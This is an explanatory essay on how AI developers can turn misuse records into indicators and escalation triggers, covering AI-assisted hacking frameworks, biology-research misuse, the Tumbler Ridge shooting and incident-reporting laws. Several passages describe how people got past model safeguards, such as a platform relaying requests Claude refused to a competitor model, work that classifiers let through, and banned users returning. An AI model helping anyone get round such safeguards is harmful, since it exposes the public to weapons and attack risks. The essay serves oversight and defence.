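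Anthropic had described this kind of attack in its report of 10 September, 11 weeks before the NCSC's report. Anthropic warned that autonomous attack methods had spread to every class of actor it had investigated. It said anyone could download frameworks such as PentAGI, which the NCSC also named later, and advised readers to assume that any motivated actor had these abilities. The method had been public since November 2025, when Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002.

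A defender could have used this information to prepare. But the report gave no overall figures for the scale of misuse, as Martin points out in his article on the Russian group, so it couldn't show that attacks were increasing or by how much. It also covered only operations that Anthropic had stopped by August, before the rise that the NCSC observed. Nor was Anthropic's report the first warning. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, had warned that AI would transform hacking within months.

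Better statistics from AI developers might not have shown the full rise in attacks. The NCSC found that attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Both leave gaps in developers' records, so a ban count could have stayed flat through the autumn while attacks increased.

Counting the tools in use might have given a faster signal. ThreatRoundup cites internet scans that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the program on 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but scans don't depend on victims reporting anything.

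For individual operations, the order of publication can be the reverse. Microsoft described the hotel attacks six weeks before Anthropic did, although Anthropic had helped with the investigation. The dates of public reports therefore do not reliably show who knew first.

One autumn is too little evidence to call company reports a reliable leading indicator. Showing that they are reliable would require a list of all their warnings, including those not followed by a rise in attacks. The agencies' warnings don't help much with measuring the rise. The FBI, for example, named no victims and didn't say how many incidents there were.

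### Rare and irreversible harm

A developer can learn from the first cases of fraud and protect later victims. This doesn't work for a biological attack that could kill many people, because the first case may be the catastrophe. People disagree about whether misuse records are any use for such harms.

A few years without an attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that none will happen in 10 years. It would take about 300 years without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% a year, and AI models change far too quickly for such a long record to be useful.

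The most dangerous actors are likely to be the hardest to detect. Biological research is often dual-use: the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic points out that an openly stated wish to cause harm often suggests an unsophisticated actor, since a more capable one can present the work as ordinary science. Some researchers may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands who worked for the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

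Anthropic acted without waiting for an attack. Tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Tests no longer clearly showed this for its latest models, so it released Fable 5 with stronger restrictions on biology. Anthropic based this decision on what the model might be able to do, so a low number of past cases would not have justified delaying the restrictions.

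The argument for using misuse records is that capability tests can't show who will try to use a model, how they will get access or whether the safeguards will stop them. The September report includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't allege that any of these people intended harm. The cases are still useful in three ways.

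Misuse reports can correct a threat model, which is a developer's description of who might attack and how. Anthropic had aimed its earlier biology safeguards mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. The people in these cases were working scientists, some of them on state-supported projects. In one case, dozens of life scientists used a platform that hid their location and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A threat model built around a lone beginner using a single chatbot would not have covered this case.

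The cases also exposed failures in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts behind that platform in May, but the operator was back within days. Some of its users continued to reach Claude through partners under arrangements in which Anthropic kept no record of the conversations. In another case, Claude wrote a complete grant application for sensitive virus research in about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it. In two further cases, on toxins, the classifiers let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop something else. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone aren't enough and that it needs to verify who its users are before giving them the most advanced biological capabilities. A test of the classifiers on known weapons could have produced excellent results without revealing these failures.

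Misuse records can reveal preparation for an attack. A ban comes after the misuse, but it may come long before any attack could happen, because turning research into a weapon would take much more work. One of the researchers was at a very early stage of planning experiments but probably had access to the virus samples. If such a project were part of a weapons programme, a developer might notice it months or years before anyone could use the result.

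Most signs of preparation will be false alarms. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Nobody knows how often such projects lead to weapons, so the developer can't estimate the probability of an attack from their number. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein told The New York Times that even after a detailed investigation, Anthropic did not know whether the research in the first case was meant for a weapon.

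The disagreement is therefore mainly about what a low count can justify. Capability tests and threat models should determine the safeguards for catastrophic harms before a model's release. Misuse cases can then show that the safeguards need to be stronger or that they protect against the wrong people. A developer can't conclude from an absence of cases that weaker safeguards would be safe, because it would probably see none for years even if the risk were unacceptably high.

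## Defining the indicator and setting its escalation triggers

Misuse figures can rise or fall for several reasons, so a developer has to write down in advance what it counts, which other figures it will read alongside the count, and what it will do at each level of the count.

### A definition sheet

This invented sheet defines one possible indicator, the number of confirmed high-severity operations per million active accounts per month:

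| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| Question | Among accounts active on the service, how many serious misuse operations begin each month? |
| Unit | One operation, meaning all the accounts that investigators attribute to one threat actor. An actor who returns after a ban stays in the same operation. |
| Confirmed | Two reviewers agree, independently and from the evidence, that the actor broke the rules. A classifier flag isn't enough. |
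| High severity | The top class of the developer's severity scale, judged by what the actor tried to do |
| Model's response | Recorded for each case as refused, answered or stopped before completion. All three count. |
| Month | The month of the first known act of misuse, not of the ban |
| Exposure | Accounts that sent at least one message that month, without test accounts and accounts banned within a day of opening |
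| Detection channels | Classifiers, hash matching, account linking, user reports and outside tips. Each case lists every channel that found it, and which was first. |
| Delay correction | Cases so far, divided by the share usually found by that point. No estimate until that share reaches 40%. |
| Owner | One named person, who answers for the number and for acting on it |
| Change log | Date of every change to rules, detectors, severity scale or review staff, with its measured effect |

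A developer could reasonably make some of these choices differently. For example, one that wanted to measure only the help people received would leave out refused requests. But it is important that a developer keeps to its choices.

A narrow inclusion rule can also hide a problem. When Mengesha and colleagues search incident databases, they record partial matches, which meet some of their conditions but not all, and treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too specific. A developer can do the same with its rejected cases. If it confirms nine operations in a month and rejects 40 that failed only the same one condition, it should reexamine that condition.

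The change log needs to record how much each rule change affects the count, as well as the date of the change. If the developer starts counting stalking as high severity in March, and this raises the monthly average from nine operations to 12, anyone comparing February with June needs to know that about three of June's cases come from the new rule.

Campos and colleagues propose an owner who is personally responsible for managing a particular risk. They also propose board-level oversight of senior managers' decisions and an independent audit function that can challenge those decisions. The auditors could re-review a random sample of cases each quarter. The sample should include rejected cases, because an owner can lower the count by rejecting more cases.

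### Paired control indicators

The count of operations can fall because the developer has stopped finding them, so it needs control indicators next to it. These four cover different failures (the limits are again invented):

| Control indicator | Limit | What a bad result suggests | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted high-severity cases caught | At least 75% | Detectors or reviewers miss serious misuse | The planted cases were too easy |
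| Median time from first known act to ban | At most 14 days | Slow detection or a backlog | Nobody has found the slowest cases yet |
| Share of operations that outsiders found first | At most 20% | The developer misses what others can see | Outsiders have stopped looking or sending tips |
| Bans overturned per 1,000 bans | At most 2 | The developer bans too many innocent users | Reviewers reject valid appeals |

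Suppose the count drops from nine operations a month to five while the share of planted cases caught drops from 75% to 40%. The estimated total goes from 9 / 0.75 = 12 to 5 / 0.40 = 12.5. The amount of misuse has hardly changed, but the developer now misses more than seven operations a month instead of three. If misuse grew, the 75% limit would have to rise to keep the developer within the same risk tolerance.

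### Three kinds of trigger

A fixed count is the simplest trigger. The developer might decide to act whenever it confirms 20 operations in a month, because its investigators can't handle more or because more would exceed its risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as the US aviation regulator does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Without such a rule for misuse, the developer has to choose the number and justify it. A fixed count doesn't adjust for growth, so a service that doubles its users may reach the limit even if their behavior hasn't changed.

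Another option is to act when the count departs from its usual range. If operations occur independently and at a steady rate, monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. A common rule puts the alarm three standard deviations above the average. For an average of nine operations a month, that gives:

alarm level = 9 + 3 × √9 = 18

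If misuse stayed the same, the count would reach 18 in about 0.5% of months, or once in 16 years. If misuse doubled, the alarm would have a 53% chance of going off each month, so the developer would usually know within two or three months. A 50% increase would set off the alarm in only 14% of months, so detecting it would take about seven months on average. An alarm set at 77 operations over six months would catch a 50% increase about 69% of the time, compared with 59% for six separate monthly checks, and would give fewer false alarms.

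Real cases tend to come in clusters, because one tip can expose several operations and a new attack tool can attract many users in the same week. Suppose the variance is three times the average instead of equal to it. An alarm at 18 would then go off by chance in about 7% of months, or more than once every year and a half, and staff would soon ignore it. With this larger variance, the three-standard-deviation rule puts the alarm at 25. False alarms would then come about once in eight years, but a doubling of misuse would trigger the alarm in only 18% of months. The developer should therefore measure the variance in its own past counts before setting the alarm level.

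The expected range also has to change with the number of active accounts. Nine operations among 30 million accounts is a rate of 0.3 per million. If the service grows to 60 million accounts, the developer should expect 18 operations at the same rate. The alarm level (without clustering) then rises to 31 rather than doubling to 36, because larger counts vary less in proportion to their size. For a recent month, the alarm level also has to allow for cases that investigators haven't found yet. If they usually find 40% of cases within a month, the developer should expect them to have found 3.6 of the original nine by then, and 10 would already be unusual.

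This kind of alarm can miss a slow increase if the developer keeps updating the average. Suppose misuse grows by 3% a month for two years, roughly doubling, and the developer always uses the average of the past 12 months. By the end, the alarm level would have risen to 27, and the chance of reaching it in a given month would be about 3%. A fixed ceiling alongside the range solves this because it changes only when someone decides to change it.

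Neither method suits extremely rare harms. If a developer expects one serious weapons case every five years, there is no usual range, and waiting for several cases would delay the response too long. The number of cases is less important here than what each one contains, so a single case of a specified kind has to be enough to trigger escalation, such as "a user obtained detailed help with a biological weapon despite the safeguards" or "a reviewer believes a user may kill someone".

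### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the suspect described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged her posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

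OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026).

The warning was in the content of one record, and several employees had noticed it. A monthly count would not have helped, because the case would have added one operation, and going from nine to ten is well within the usual range. Most control indicators would have looked good, since the detector worked, people reviewed the flag and OpenAI banned the account.

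The word "imminent" also fits this kind of evidence badly. Chat records may show an interest in violence months before an attack (eight months in this case), when no date or target exists. If developers escalate only when an attack seems imminent, they lose most of the advance notice that the records can provide.

The ban also didn't keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public. As a control indicator, a developer could have testers return after a ban and count how many its system recognises.

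In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and that a user no longer had to mention a target, means and timing for the company to contact the police. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Work on the new criteria had begun "several months" before the letter, possibly before the shooting, but O'Leary doesn't mention reviewing old bans under them. A developer that loosens its criteria for calling the police should also apply the new criteria to closed cases, starting with the ones that staff disagreed about.

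A call from OpenAI might have persuaded the police to do more, but it might not have prevented the shooting. According to The Wall Street Journal, the police already knew Van Rootselaar, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. OpenAI said it weighs the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

OpenAI now makes more than 200 law enforcement referrals a quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many users or arrests were involved. In one cited case, a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early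 2027. Because the referral criteria have become looser, a rise in referrals would be weak evidence of more planned violence.

Much of the difficulty comes from treating whether to investigate further and whether to call the police as one decision. The trigger for internal investigation can be far more sensitive, because a false alarm takes only a few hours of a senior person's time and doesn't send police to anyone's door. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar step, in which cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation before any referral. Disagreement among reviewers would be a good trigger for this step. One named person should then decide within a day, write down the reasons and review the case again if the user returns.

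### What each trigger should cause

A trigger needs an action attached to it, or the alarm will only produce a meeting. These pairings seem reasonable for the main types of misuse:

| Type of misuse | Main trigger | First action | Next action if the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and ordinary fraud | Fixed count | Add reviewers and check sign-ups | Make it harder to open accounts in bulk |
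| Hacking and propaganda | Departure from the usual range | The owner checks within a week whether users, rules or detectors changed | Change the safeguards and tell the board |
| A threat to someone's life | Single case | Senior review within a day | Tell the police and search for the user's other accounts |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Single case that got past the safeguards | Restrict the capability at once and tell the board | Tell the authorities and keep the restriction until the fix passes tests |

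For hacking, a rise in the count should lead to a review first, because it could come from more misuse or from better detection. Restricting access immediately would penalize legitimate security researchers every time a detector improved. For weapons, the developer should restrict access first, because others could use the same gap during a week of investigation. Legitimate biologists will lose some access, so the developer should also set a date for reviewing the restriction.

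Some cases call for more than one trigger. A developer may find only eight hacking cases in a month, which is an ordinary number, but one of them may be an operation that got into a hospital's systems. That case should go to the board regardless of the monthly count.

If the owner decides not to act on an alarm, they should record the decision and their reasons. The auditors can later check whether the decision was right and whether the owner keeps giving the same excuse.

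### Legal duties are a minimum

Several laws require developers to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires this for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Its Code of Practice, which companies can follow as one way to comply, sets the deadlines.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Incidents in which a model directly or indirectly led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model. | From learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
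| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar "critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes New York's definition of a catastrophic risk. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. California's definition is very similar. The American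 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting.

Most operations in threat reports fall far below these levels. Anthropic had not confirmed that the fake recruiter defrauded anyone. In GTG-1002, humans approved important steps, and no published estimate of the damage comes close to $1 billion. Propaganda campaigns rarely injure people directly. Developers also stop many operations before learning of any harm, whereas these duties mostly begin after harm has occurred.

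Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall outside both state laws, because the dead and injured (eight and at least 25) numbered fewer than 50 and a person carried out the attack with guns. The EU rules are broader and might require OpenAI to report a similar shooting in Europe if ChatGPT had contributed to it, but only after people had died. Neither the state laws nor the EU rules would have required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025.

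A law can set a much lower threshold, as it does for reports to NCMEC, where one suspected image of child sexual abuse is enough. Canada may also go further on violence. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, asked for a national threshold for alerting the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would require crisis intervention protocols for chatbot conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

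A developer that used only the legal definitions for its indicator would probably record zero in almost every month. It would do better to build the legal deadlines into its single-case triggers, so that a lawyer sees any potentially reportable case on the first day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which New York's governor described the 72-hour reporting deadline as running from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. On that reading, a company that takes three weeks to reach a determination still has three days to report, so it should set its own time limit for deciding.

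### The incentive to look less

If managers lose their bonuses when the count is high, they can easily lower it by delaying audits, asking reviewers for more proof, counting separate operations as one or leaving an investigator's post empty. In the earlier example, cutting detection from 75% to 40% lowered the count from nine to five without preventing any operations. This can happen without dishonesty, because a manager with a limited budget may put less of it into work that produces bad news.

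Legal liability can push in the same direction. The government of British Columbia, along with survivors and witnesses, is suing OpenAI for negligence. On 3 December 2026 a US judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Much of the public anger is about OpenAI flagging the account but not telling the police. A company with no detector would have had no warning to explain, so liability can give developers a reason not to build one. Courts and regulators can reduce this incentive by also asking what a reasonably careful developer would have found.

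Internally, the company should use the count of operations to trigger investigations, never as a performance target. It can hold managers accountable for the control indicators instead, but these also need protection from manipulation. A team that writes its own planted cases can make them easy, and a team that handles appeals against its own bans can reduce the number overturned by rejecting the appeals. Someone who reports to the auditors should write the planted cases and handle the appeals.

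Aviation has encouraged people to report bad news for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it shares a report. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA welcomes large numbers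 of reports, and it warns users that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

The comparison works well for a developer's employees. A reviewer who cleared an account that later turned out to be dangerous is in much the same position as the United crew, and colleagues can learn from the mistake only if the reviewer admits it. Employees who think their leaders are wrong not to call the police could tell the auditors confidentially. Developers could also exchange descriptions of near misses, since a method that almost got past one developer's safeguards may work on another's.

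Self-reporting doesn't work for threat actors, who will not report themselves, so a developer still needs detectors and audits. AI also has no close equivalent of NASA's role in aviation, where it is trusted to collect reports and has no power to punish. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may make companies more willing to report. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the office receiving the reports sits within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to enforce the law. Pilots objected to a similar arrangement in 1975. NASA publishes a searchable database of anonymised reports so that other crews can learn from them, whereas Mengesha and colleagues note that neither New York's law nor California's requires public disclosure of incidents.
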